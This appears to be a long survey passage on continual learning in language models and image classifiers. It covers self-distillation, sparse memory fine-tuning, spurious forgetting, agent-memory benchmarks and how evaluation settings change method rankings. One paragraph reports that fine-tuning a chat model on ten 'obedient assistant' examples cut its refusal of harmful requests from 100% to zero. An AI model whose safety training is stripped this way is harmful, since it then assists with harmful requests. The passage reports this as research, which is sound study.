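The next table shows accuracy on each new task, then the average on the six general benchmarks. "Repair" means extra training after supervised fine-tuning to bring the model back toward its original behavior on general prompts.

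| Training | Chemistry | General | Tool use | General | Medicine | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 65.5 | 42.9 | 65.5 | 30.1 | 65.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.2 | 53.4 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 35.5 | 60.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning and repair | 66.0 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 35.6 | 62.6 |
| SDFT | 70.2 | 64.5 | 70.6 | 65.4 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

Models trained with SDFT learned more on every task than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, and their scores on the general benchmarks fell by at most one point. When one model learned all three skills in turn, it kept the earlier ones with SDFT but not with supervised fine-tuning.

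SDFT's advantage in learning a new task is harder to explain than its advantage in remembering old ones. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds little difference between self-distillation and supervised fine-tuning when a model learns a single task. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on expert answers doesn't learn to recover from its own mistakes. In their tool-use test, training on answers the teacher had written in advance also did worse than SDFT, so having a good teacher doesn't fully explain the advantage.

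SDFT also taught the model new facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025. The model then answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning. On questions that required combining or applying the facts, the scores were 98% and 80%. A model that could look up the right article every time scored 91% on the direct questions and 100% on the others.

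SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long, because the model has to write answers during training. It depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its context. On chemistry, SDFT did worse than supervised fine-tuning for a model with 3 billion parameters, but scored four points higher with 7 billion and seven points higher with 14 billion. It had trouble teaching a model to reason step by step if the model didn't already do so. Some trained models also began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text" when they hadn't been given any text.

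### Sparse memory fine-tuning

SDFT can change every weight in the model. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues instead limited each update to a tiny part of a large memory. They took a model with 1.3 billion parameters and replaced one ordinary layer with a memory of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, both learned in training. For each token, the layer finds the 32 keys that best match its input and combines the values in those slots. It does this four times in parallel.

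Updating every slot that a new fact uses still causes forgetting, because some of those slots also serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore look for slots that the new text uses heavily but ordinary text rarely uses. They score each slot with TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

Score = (slot's share of all memory accesses in the new batch) × ln((B + 1) / (b + 1))

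Here B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text (1,000 in the main tests), and b is the number of those batches that used the slot. A slot that gets 1% of the accesses in the new batch but was used in 900 of the 1,000 ordinary batches scores about 0.001. A slot that gets only 0.5% of the accesses but was used in nine ordinary batches scores about 0.023. The method updates the highest-scoring slots and freezes the rest of the model.

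The idea is similar to EWC's, but most weights cannot change at all, and the method needs no task boundaries. The chosen slots can still overlap with those that store older knowledge, so unlike PackNet, the method doesn't rule out forgetting.

In the main test, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, from several rewordings of each. Lin and colleagues measured forgetting with Natural Questions, a separate set of factual questions. The model's score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA, and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning, which updated only 500 memory slots at a time. The model learned the new facts at least as well with sparse memory fine-tuning as with the other two methods. It also forgot less with this method when it learned from a stream of Wikipedia passages.

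The choice of optimizer accounts for part of the gap. Sparse memory fine-tuning used plain gradient descent, while the other methods used AdamW. Switching the other methods to plain gradient descent made them forget less, but they also learned less. When every method used AdamW, sparse memory fine-tuning still forgot less than the others.

Most existing models have no such memory. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added one to a finished half-billion-parameter model by replacing three of its layers. This damaged the model at first, so they had to train the new layers on general conversations before teaching it anything new. In their tests, sparse updates caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but the best way to choose slots differed between two sets of questions. The fully fine-tuned model also learned less of the new material, so it may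 not have been a strong baseline.

Lin and colleagues note that looking facts up in documents is the obvious solution for the kind of task they tested. They ultimately want models to improve at skills such as coding, where there may be no suitable document to look up. They have not yet shown that sparse updates can improve such skills.

### Lost knowledge or a lost answer format?

A lower benchmark score doesn't show what the model has lost. *TRACE* trains a model on eight tasks in turn, including Chinese opinion classification, summaries of council meetings, code completion and arithmetic. Afterwards, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 28.8% to 2%. Models also got worse at following instructions, though most improved at answering questions in several languages.

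The ranking of training methods depended on which abilities Wang and colleagues tested. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model averaged 48.7 on the eight new tasks after full fine-tuning, but only 12.7 after training with LoRA, because it forgot the earlier tasks. However, LoRA did less damage than full fine-tuning to the model's general abilities. With replay, the model averaged 55.5 on the new tasks, and later training slightly improved average performance on earlier ones.

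Zheng, Cai and colleagues argue in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) that in many such losses, the model still has the knowledge but fails to apply it. To test this, they trained a new model on 100,000 invented biographies. The model learned to answer questions about these people, and then about 20,000 new ones. Within 150 training steps on the new people, its accuracy on the old ones fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

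Zheng and colleagues then retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. The two halves did not overlap, so retraining could not supply the answers to the test questions. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for copies from the end of training. Most of the knowledge had therefore survived. This is stronger evidence than fast relearning of the same material, which researchers had used to detect hidden memories in early networks.

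Freezing the lowest layers of the network raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, compared with 13% for EWC and 77% for replay with a fifth of the old data. Freezing is useful when the old data are no longer available, but it prevented only about half as much of the loss as replay did. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that the problem lies mainly in the first few tokens of an answer and that retraining only the output layers can restore performance.

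*TRACE*'s scoring makes it easy to mistake a changed answer format for lost knowledge. *SAE-FD* (2026) explains that four of the eight *TRACE* tasks require an exact match with the reference answer. If the reference is "B" and the model writes "The answer is B", the answer scores zero. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the *TRACE* training with a newer Llama model, accuracy on some tasks fell to zero and then recovered while the model trained on other tasks.

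The collapse on GSM8K may partly have a similar cause. The arithmetic examples in *TRACE* give only the final number, so they may teach a model to skip the working it needs for harder problems. Wang and colleagues found that adding reasoning to the training examples helped preserve abilities. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a reasoning model on medical answers with no working, its answers became 29% shorter and its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%.

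In their chemistry test, supervised fine-tuning also damaged instruction following. It lowered the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, from 74.3 to 35.3. That drop makes up more than half of the net loss across the six benchmarks. The score on MMLU, which tests knowledge of many subjects, fell only from 71.7 to 64.6.

Some forgetting involves more than answer format, however. *RL's Razor* compared models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training, a check that doesn't depend on how a model phrases its answers. On a scale where 1 means no change, similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning that reached similar accuracy on the new task. Supervised fine-tuning had changed more than the last step of producing an answer, though a changed representation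 can still contain the old knowledge.

A model that fails to apply its safety training can be as harmful as one that has lost it. Hou and colleagues cite *TRACE* as evidence that sequential training erodes safety, but the main declines Wang and colleagues report in that paper are in general ability and instruction following. In a clearer case, Zheng and colleagues trained a Llama 2 chat model on ten examples that gave it a new identity as an obedient assistant. The share of harmful requests it resisted fell from 100% to zero, then returned to about 99% after training on ten refusals. This suggests that a developer who notices the problem can fix it quickly, but the model is unsafe to use until then.

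### Do deployed models learn from use?

Lin and colleagues at Meta wrote in October 2025 that modern language models are "typically static after deployment", and Shenfeld and colleagues described them the same way in January 2026. Models could adapt to what was in their prompt or in documents they retrieved, but they did not update their weights to learn from experience. These general descriptions don't rule out exceptions among particular products.

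Developers keep changing models after release, but mostly by training and publishing new versions, as Hou and colleagues describe in their 2026 survey. They can test each version for forgetting before anyone uses it. A model that updated its weights during use would need such tests while it was running, because of the stability gap. Much recent work on learning after release instead leaves the weights unchanged and stores experience outside the model.

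## Continual Learning Bench and agents that learn from experience

The simplest way for a language-model agent to learn without changing its weights is to leave its whole history in the context, so the model reads its earlier attempts and their results again before each new answer. The cost rises as the history grows, and the context eventually fills up. Other agents rely on the "harness", the software around the model, to store or compress their experience:

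- A notepad holds notes that the model writes and revises itself. The harness puts them at the start of each new step.
- Mem0, a retrieval store, extracts short memories from each step and later looks up the ones most relevant to the current step.
- ACE keeps a playbook of lessons and updates it after every problem.
- The coding agents Claude Code and Codex continue one long conversation and automatically compress it as it grows.

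An agent that learns by keeping notes isn't retrained, so new training can't overwrite what the model learned earlier. But the notes can be wrong or out of date, and the model can fail to use them.

### Why a high score does not show learning

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, the highest result at that time, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The benchmark tests how well a model picks up skills within an environment, so the score partly reflects learning, but a model that reasons better from the first move would also score higher.

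Comparing the same model with and without memory is more informative. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that access to files that lasted between sessions improved the model's performance in the card game Slay the Spire three times more than it improved that of Opus 4.8, an earlier model. The announcement doesn't include the underlying scores, so the size of either improvement is unclear.

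Epoch AI found no such benefit in another card game, Earthborne Rangers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played up to 30 times and were encouraged to take notes, but their scores did not improve. All three stayed far below an expert human's score of 20 out of 21. The test did not include Fable 5, so it is unclear whether the model or the game explains the difference.

Suppose one system scores 0.80 on each of ten problems, while another starts at 0.30 and climbs to 0.60. The first has the higher average, but only the second improves. Even then, a score can rise without any learning if the later problems are easier. To isolate the effect of learning, an experimenter has to run the same system on the same problems with its memory erased before each one, then compare the scores.

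The problems also need something in common. Researchers can't just string together questions from an existing test, as Parth Asawa, who leads the benchmark project, explained in a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026). The problems in a mathematics competition, for example, are unrelated, so solving the first is little help with the second.

### Six tasks with hidden structure

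*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains six sequences of problems, 301 problems in total. Each sequence has hidden structure that an agent can discover from experience but could not know from its earlier training.

| Task | Problems | What the agent can learn | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring radio signals | 90 | which channels exist, including silent ones | overlap with the frequencies really in use |
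| Fixing software bugs | 19 | how two code repositories are organized | steps saved on each successful fix |
| Forecasting patient survival | 20 | how traits affect survival from a fictional disease | improvement over one estimate for everyone |
| Querying a database | 40 | where the data are and how they are coded | queries saved on each correct answer |
| Playing poker | 120 | the fixed strategies of three opponents | profit |
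| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | growth rates and the effects of price | accuracy of the forecast |

Two of the researchers reviewed each task, and then two or three experts in the field checked it. The experts judged whether the work was realistic, whether early discoveries would help later, and whether performance should measurably improve. They spent an average of 2.14 hours on each round of review.

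Most of the tasks also change partway through. For example, the poker opponent switches strategy and later returns to an earlier one. In the radio task, the true set of channels stays the same, but some channels are almost silent until late in the sequence.

The survival task fits the design least well. Asawa and colleagues require an environment that gives useful feedback, but in this task the agent never receives its score and has to work out the answer by comparing studies that use different variables and biased samples of patients. The experts judged the task learnable, but most systems gained little or nothing from experience on it.

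### Forty questions about a database

In the database task, the agent answers questions about Amazon products and reviews in three categories: office products, electronics and musical instruments. It gets no description of the database, which is designed to be confusing. The electronics reviews are in a table called "g2_reviews", and a column called "vrf" records whether a purchase was verified. Electronics prices are in cents, while prices in the other categories are in dollars. Some columns are deliberately misleading, such as an outdated average rating that exists for only 30% of office products.

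The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a correct one earns

r = 1 − (queries used / 15)

The eighth question is how many electronics purchases were verified. An agent that remembers the table and column needs one query and earns 0.93, while an agent that has to find them again might need three and earn 0.80. Saving a couple of queries is therefore worth much less than avoiding a wrong answer. In the experiments, agents without memory often earned zero on a question, and memory helped largely by preventing these failures.

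After question 20, the database changes. Electronics gets a new column with updated prices, but the old column remains, so a query the agent remembers still runs but returns outdated prices. Office product reviews get a new column for verified purchases, but only 70% of them have a value in it. The dates of instrument reviews move to separate year and month columns, and 30% of the original dates disappear.

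Asawa said in the Snorkel AI talk that the agent is told about the migration. The second half therefore tests whether the agent can decide which of its old knowledge still applies, more than whether it notices the change.

### How gain works

The six tasks use different reward scales, so Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain (the extra reward that experience brings) by the room for improvement:

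Normalized gain = (A − B) / (M − B)

Here A is the average reward with experience, B is the average with resets, and M is the highest possible average. If a system averages 0.30 with resets and 0.45 with experience, and the maximum is 0.90, its normalized gain is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%. Continual World's measure of forward transfer has the same form.

A system that improves from 0.70 to 0.75 also has a normalized gain of 25%, although its reward rose by only a third as much. The benchmark therefore also reports normalized reward, which replaces B with the score of GPT-5.4 without memory. This gives every system the same reference point. A negative value means the system did worse than GPT-5.4 with no experience.

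### Results

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and memory. All except Codex ran through the tasks five times, usually with the problems in different orders. Codex mostly ran once. The table gives averages over the six tasks with 95% confidence intervals, and the total cost of one run through all six.

| Model | Memory | Normalized gain | Normalized reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
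| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | full history | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 22.3% | $30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 19.0% | $38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | notepad | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 3.5% | $31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | 15.1% | $18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | full history | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | 6.6% | $27.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% ± 2.5 | 4.6% | $62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | notepad | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 8.0% | $14.3 |
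| Claude Opus 4.7 | full history | 19.5% ± 4.1 | 10.2% | $49.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | full history | 16.4% ± 3.8 | 8.0% | $7.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | notepad | 9.4% ± 3.0 | −0.2% | $13.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | full history | 6.2% ± 3.8 | −5.6% | $15.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history had the highest gain and the highest reward. Larger models did not learn more from experience. Opus 4.7 gained less than Sonnet 4.6 at a higher cost, and Gemini 3 Flash gained more than Gemini 3.1 Pro at half the cost.

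Almost half of Sonnet's average comes from the sales task. Applying the formula to the totals for each task gives a gain of 71% on sales and an average of 16% on the other five. The company in the sales task deletes old records each year, so an agent that starts afresh sees only one store's sales for one year. An agent with experience can build up several years of data from three stores, and it keeps its files from one problem to the next whatever memory system it uses. Every system except ACE gained more than 30% on this task, so having more data probably accounts for much of the measured learning.

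### Does plain context beat memory systems?

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. The fairest comparison uses the same model throughout, so the next table gives normalized gain for GPT-5.4, calculated from the totals for each task.

| Task | Full history | Mem0 | Notepad | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio signals | 38% | 20% | 17% | 0% |
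| Software bugs | 7% | 27% | 6% | 18% |
| Patient survival | −2% | −3% | −48% | 13% |
| Database | 24% | 36% | 19% | 7% |
| Poker | −4% | −2% | 0% | 0% |
| Furniture sales | 57% | 42% | 53% | 13% |

Mem0 and the full history tied on average gain and cost almost the same. The full history did better on radio signals and sales, and Mem0 did better on software bugs and the database. The margins of error on the average gains, 5.9 and 9.1 points, are too wide to tell which is better. The full history had a higher normalized reward, but the margins of error overlap there too.

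The notepad's average depends heavily on the survival task, where its gain was −48%. Without that task, its average would be 19%, compared with about 24% for the full history and 25% for Mem0. The negative gain partly reflects an unusually high baseline, the score without memory. GPT-5.4's baseline on that task totaled 1.38 in the notepad setup, 0.99 in the full-history setup and 0.38 in the ACE setup. Different prompts may explain some of the difference, but Asawa and colleagues ran each baseline only once, and the error margins don't include random variation in the baseline.

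With Sonnet 4.6, the notepad gained seven points less than the full history, and more than half of that gap came from poker. The agent won 317 big blinds (the game's standard bet) over 120 hands without memory, but only 115 with its notes. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad was slightly ahead of the full history, though the margins of error again overlap.

The results also depend on how the averages are calculated. The public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, lists gains with GPT-5.4 of 22.4% for Mem0, 18.9% for the full history and 15.6% for the notepad. For Sonnet 4.6, it lists a gain of 24.1% both with the full history and with Claude Code. In late 2026 the leaderboard still covered only the original 12 systems and no models released since June.

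Adding a memory system did not reliably help. ACE cost more than three times as much as using the full history and produced less than half the gain. However, ACE had the highest reward on software bugs, and the full history came first on only two of the six tasks.

In the talk, Asawa guessed that notes can hinder a model when conditions change, because it may already rely on what it has written and be slow to revise it. He said he would have to study particular failures to give a full answer.

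### Carrying lessons into a new stage

Asawa and colleagues also split normalized gain into two terms. The stability term covers the first problem of each new stage, when the agent has only experience from earlier stages to rely on. The plasticity term covers the remaining problems, after the agent has had some experience of the current stage. Each term is

(share of all problems in the group) × (average gain in the group) / (M − B)

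and the two add up to the normalized gain.

By this measure, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable but adapted less well to new information. Full-history agents and Claude Code were the most plastic. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no stability, which suggests that what they learned in one stage helped little at the start of the next.

The stability term is small partly because of how it is defined. Suppose an agent in the database task gains 0.40 on every question except the first, when it has no experience, and that M − B is 0.80. Only questions 1 and 21 open a stage, and their average gain is 0.20. The stability term is then (2/40) × 0.20 / 0.80, or 1.25%, and the plasticity term is 47.5%, even though the agent gained as much right after the migration as on any other question.

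The paper's figures don't quite fit the formula either. On radio signals, it reports stability of 13.5% for Opus 4.7 and 9% for Codex, but with only three stages in 90 scans, the formula gives at most about 4%.

In one record from the sales task, an agent reacted to the latest result each time and ignored the longer history. It first decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. After the next score, it decided that it had underestimated demand and forecast growth from 321 to 580 over five years.

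In the survival task, an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients. The current study lacked the variables that defined 28 of them. The agent had already seen the evidence it needed in earlier studies that included those variables, but it decided that the groups belonged to some other study. It gave all 28 the same estimate and earned almost nothing.

### Short sequences and fixed weights

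Asawa and colleagues kept most of the sequences to tens of problems to limit cost and make the tasks easier to check. A deployed agent might handle thousands. Over that many problems, a full history could become less useful because it would no longer fit in the context and old details would be harder to find.

They also did not test any method that updates a model's weights, such as self-distillation or sparse memory fine-tuning. Asawa expects such methods to matter most in the long run. He would go further and train models from scratch with an early stage for learning how to learn, much like OML's meta-training. The benchmark has not yet produced evidence for or against either idea. It also has no human scores for comparison, though Snorkel AI is working on them for some tasks.

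### AgentCL and controlled reuse

Continual Learning Bench leaves the agent to discover what its problems have in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) controls more directly what tasks share. It builds sequences in which later tasks can reuse particular solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. In a coding sequence, for example, one task might involve reading dates from a file, another removing duplicate records, and a third doing both. It compares these sequences with "naive" ones, where nothing guarantees that earlier work will be useful.

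The tasks cover coding, online research and language reasoning. Shu and colleagues found that naive sequences barely distinguished good memory designs from bad ones, while the controlled sequences showed clearer differences in how well agents picked up reusable knowledge. On naive sequences and separate test tasks, memory often helped only a little and sometimes hurt performance.

A controlled sequence tests whether a memory system can reuse experience that is certain to be useful, while a naive sequence, which may be closer to ordinary use, tests whether the same system does harm when little of its experience applies. Shu and colleagues also built MemProbe, which stores past interactions, general insights and skills, and filters out unreliable experience before saving it. They use it to test how such design choices affect learning.

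Other benchmarks test longer or more realistic sequences. *ContinualSkillBench* has five domains, each with 100 linked subtasks of increasing difficulty. Working through them in order generally improved performance, but the benefit varied widely between models and domains.

The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) simulates office work with 19 applications and almost 24,000 real files. In its main setting, an agent has to pass each level to unlock the next. This resembles a career more than a fixed list of problems does, but an agent that fails early can't learn from the later levels. The number of levels an agent passes therefore depends on its starting ability as well as how much it learns.

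*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) applies the idea to machine-learning research. In each task, an agent forms hypotheses, edits and runs code, and chooses a final solution within a fixed budget. The benchmark measures how experience from earlier projects changes the agent's starting point, the ideas it explores and its final result.

*SCLATE* (2026) provides software for comparing complete agents over simulated days or weeks. It tested three harnesses (Claude Code, Codex and Hermes) using ten models, with either the harness's own memory or an outside system such as Mem0. Models differed widely in how they used the same harness and memory, so a memory system that helps one model may not help another.

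## How test settings change the ranking of methods

Every comparison of continual learning methods fixes conditions that are not part of the methods, such as how much training each one gets and what it may store. Some of these conditions have come up already: Elastic Weight Consolidation's accuracy on pairs of digits drops from 99% to 20% without task labels, learners as simple as GDumb do well on some popular benchmarks, and short streams hide the loss of plasticity. Several research groups have rerun existing methods under other conditions, and the ranking often changed.

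### Tuning on the stream used for the test

Hyperparameters are the numbers an experimenter sets before training, such as the learning rate or the strength of EWC's penalty. Researchers usually run a method through the whole stream many times with different values, keep the values that work best, and report the method's score on that same stream.

A system that learns in use can't be tuned on the whole stream of tasks, because that requires information about future tasks and repeated access to past ones. Suppose a penalty strength of 100 looks best after three tasks, but 1,000 is best after ten. An experimenter can restart from the first task with 1,000, but a deployed system has already learned nine tasks with the wrong value and may no longer have their data.

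Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, point out that many papers tune hyperparameters on the test data. They propose tuning on one dataset and testing on another that has the same number of tasks and classes per task, much as a company might tune a system on public data before releasing it. For each method, they tried 30 random combinations of hyperparameters with five class orders each, then ran the best combination on the second dataset. The study took more than 8,000 runs.

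Nine of the methods trained networks from scratch. The most important for the results is Dynamically Expandable Representation (DER), which trains a new network for each task, freezes the earlier ones and classifies images using the features from all of them. Dark Experience Replay is a different method with the same initials. The newer methods FOSTER, BEEF and MEMO also expand the network, and their papers reported small improvements over DER.

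On the 100 ImageNet classes used for tuning, newer methods generally did better than older ones, as their papers had reported. On 100 other ImageNet classes, FOSTER and MEMO fell well behind DER and even behind older methods such as WA and BiC, which correct the network's bias toward new classes. BEEF failed to train with some random seeds, even with its published settings. DER was highly accurate on both sets of classes. On smaller datasets, it usually did better than FOSTER, MEMO and BEEF, though FOSTER beat it in one case. iCaRL usually did worse than plain replay.

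The results were similar for six methods that start from a pretrained model. After tuning on photographs of birds, EASE, the newest method of its type, performed about as well as RanPAC. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, EASE did much worse, while RanPAC kept its lead. RanPAC was unstable in some other tests where the two datasets differed greatly.

The most likely explanation is that the newer methods' small advantages depended on settings that suited one dataset. Poor implementations are an unlikely explanation, because the same code reproduced the published trends on the tuning datasets. Thirty random combinations may be too few for a method with many hyperparameters, but that would also have hurt the method during tuning.

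Chaudhry and colleagues had used a version of this idea that takes less compute, tuning on three tasks and testing on the rest. Another option is to keep adjusting the hyperparameters as the data stream continues. *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* (2024) compares methods that do this with methods that keep the values fixed. Cha and Cho object that two earlier methods for choosing hyperparameters during continual learning need extra training and add new hyperparameters.

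### Equal computing budgets

Papers often limit how many old examples a method may store but not how much computing it may use. *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) argues that for many companies the limit should be on computing instead. It estimates that storing the images of CLEAR, a large benchmark, costs at most six cents a month, while one training run on them costs about $100.

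One study let every method store all past data but limited training at each stage of the data stream. On a stream that added 1,000 new classes to ImageNet's 1,000, plain replay got 400 training steps per stage, with 1,500 images per step. At the fifth of the 20 stages, this covered 600,000 of the 1.5 million images seen so far, or 40%.

Methods that need more computation per step got fewer steps. Distillation got two-thirds as many because it also runs each batch through the old network. Methods that search for the most useful stored examples got half as many. The table compares plain replay, which drew equally from every class, with one of the best distillation methods.

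| Stream | Steps per stage, replay | Steps per stage, distillation | Accuracy, replay | Accuracy, distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New images in random order | 400 | 267 | 55.9% | 54.9% |
| New classes in turn | 400 | 267 | 64.9% | 64.0% |
| Landmark photographs by upload time | 100 | 67 | 35.7% | 26.4% |

Distillation was about one point behind on the first two streams but nine points behind on the landmark stream. Elaborate ways of selecting stored examples also did worse than random sampling. The results held when the researchers divided the landmark stream into 50 or 200 stages and kept the total computing the same.

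On the landmark stream, a larger computing budget narrowed distillation's gap with replay but did not close it. Distillation finished 11.4 points behind with a budget of 40 steps per stage for replay, and 3.9 points behind with 400.

The study also tested corrections to the network's last layer, such as BiC. These require almost no extra computation, so they ran for the full number of training steps, yet none consistently beat plain replay. This is probably because storage was unlimited. The corrections mainly compensate for a shortage of old examples, which doesn't arise when a learner stores everything and samples equally from each class. The result is therefore weak evidence against using them with a small buffer.

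### Counting images and networks in the same units

Papers usually give the size of a buffer as a number of images, which leaves out the old networks that some methods also store. At 3,072 bytes per image, iCaRL's buffer of 2,000 CIFAR images takes about 6 MB. A weight usually takes four bytes, so a saved copy of ResNet-18, a common image network with about 11.2 million weights, takes about 45 MB. The same space would hold about 14,600 CIFAR images, or 29% of the CIFAR-100 training data.

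*A Model or 603 Exemplars* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed how much a comparison can depend on whether methods get equal memory for networks and stored images combined. It used a small network with 463,504 weights, which takes the same space as 603 CIFAR images. After ten tasks, DER has ten such networks and iCaRL has one. Giving iCaRL the space of the nine extra networks, enough for about 5,400 more images, raised its average accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 62% to 70%.

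Storing images worked better than storing networks when the total memory budget was small, but worse when it was large. Part of the weakness of DER, which stores networks, at small budgets may be because it had to use smaller networks to fit them.

A ranking of methods on CIFAR with a fixed number of megabytes of memory may not hold for larger images. A saved ResNet-18 takes up the space of only 297 ImageNet photographs, so saving a network displaces far fewer examples on ImageNet than on CIFAR.

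In *LibContinual*, Li and colleagues apply a common memory limit to more kinds of method by counting stored images, features, saved networks, added weights and prompts in megabytes. On CIFAR-10, iCaRL's accuracy rose from about 35% with 4 MB to 91.4% with 100 MB, while WA reached 82.3% with nearly the same amount of memory as the larger iCaRL run. But 100 MB would hold about 32,500 images, almost two-thirds of the training data, so iCaRL at that size was close to joint training.

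Methods that use pretrained models needed much less extra memory. RanPAC reached 90.6% on CIFAR-100 with 16 MB. On Tiny ImageNet, increasing its memory from 16 to 439 MB raised its accuracy only from 88.3% to 89.6%.

These figures leave out the frozen pretrained model. Most of these methods use ViT-B/16, which has about 86 million weights and takes up about 344 MB, more than twice the 154 MB of the whole CIFAR-100 training set. Leaving the model out is fair when every method in a comparison uses it, but it makes pretrained methods seem to need much less memory than methods that train a small network from scratch. The paper's worked examples exaggerate the difference further, because the total for iCaRL includes the network it trains, while the total for one pretrained method includes only its added weights.

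### One pass through the data

Most class-incremental tests let a method go through each task's data many times. Li and colleagues first reran published methods under their original conditions, and most scores were within two points of the published ones. They then allowed only one pass through the data, in batches of ten images. The table shows final accuracy on CIFAR-100. The original tests did not all use the same number of tasks or stored images, so the size of each drop in accuracy is approximate.

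| Method | Starting point | Original conditions | One pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiC | random weights | 54.1% | 6.0% |
| WA | random weights | 51.6% | 9.5% |
| L2P | pretrained | 82.9% | 79.1% |
| CODA-Prompt | pretrained | 85.3% | 81.7% |
| RanPAC | pretrained | 91.8% | 88.1% |

With one pass through the data, the pretrained methods lost about four points each, while BiC and WA lost most of their accuracy. The older iCaRL scored 16.2%, higher than both BiC and WA. Li and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to too little training. One pass through CIFAR-100 in batches of ten gives only 5,000 updates, very few for a network that starts from random weights. The test therefore measures how fast a method learns as well as how much it forgets, and L2P, CODA-Prompt and RanPAC have already done much of their learning in pretraining.

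The reproductions also show that the code can affect a comparison. Two versions of replay, ER-AML and ER-ACE, were nearly tied in published results on the same test, at 24.3% and 25.8%, but scored 18.1% and 26.0% in *LibContinual*.

### Tasks that mix unrelated classes

The last assumption Li and colleagues tested is that the classes within a task resemble one another. They started with five datasets, including handwritten digits, clothes and ordinary photographs. In one test, each dataset was a separate task. In the other, they shuffled all the classes and divided them into new tasks, so one task might contain a digit, a dog and an airplane. The table shows final accuracy, with each method's rank among the 20 tested.

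| Method | One dataset per task | Rank | Mixed classes | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPF | 87.9% | 1 | 80.4% | 4 |
| RanPAC | 87.1% | 2 | 58.0% | 11 |
| ER-ACE | 85.9% | 3 | 82.7% | 1 |
| iCaRL | 81.2% | 8 | 81.8% | 2 |
| DualPrompt | 73.5% | 9 | 52.8% | 16 |
| MoE-Adapter4CL | 52.9% | 17 | 76.8% | 6 |

The scores of ER-ACE and iCaRL, which replay stored images, hardly changed. DualPrompt, which trains prompts for a frozen model, lost 21 points. Li and colleagues suggest that it relies on what a task's classes have in common, and the classes in the mixed tasks had little in common. MoE-Adapter4CL, which has several small adapters and a router that chooses among them, gained 24 points, possibly because it assigned different adapters to different kinds of image within a task.

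Li and colleagues' explanation for RanPAC's drop is less convincing. They attribute it to the method's fixed random features, which they say can't separate such different classes. But RanPAC had to separate the same classes with the same features by the end of the other test, where it scored 87.1%. The drop more likely happened because RanPAC adapts the pretrained model only on the first task, and the content of that task differed between the two tests.

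Exact ranks in the mixed test are uncertain because the standard deviation for some methods was nine or ten points, but the largest changes in rank are too big to be chance. Real streams probably fall between the two tests. For example, a shop may receive phones and snacks in one delivery, but it may also receive twenty kinds of phone.

### Trainable layers and task order

Researchers also have to decide which layers of the network to train. Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026), in *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, tested five methods on a ResNet-18, which has eight blocks of layers. They trained either all eight blocks or only the last one, two, three or six, with the rest frozen. They repeated this on five datasets with 11 task orders each, for a total of 1,375 combinations. The learner always received the task label.

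To compare rankings, they used Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of methods in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Five methods form ten pairs, so if two rankings disagree about three pairs, τ is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. The average τ across depths ranged from 0.49 on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothes) to 0.79 on KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). Changing the depth therefore reversed, on average, about two or three of the ten pairs on Fashion-MNIST and about one on KMNIST.

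The CIFAR-100 results show which methods changed rank. The paper's "DER" is probably Dark Experience Replay, because the paper describes a method that replays stored outputs, although it cites the expanding network also called DER.

| Method | Last block | Last three blocks | All eight blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 63% | 75% | 80% |
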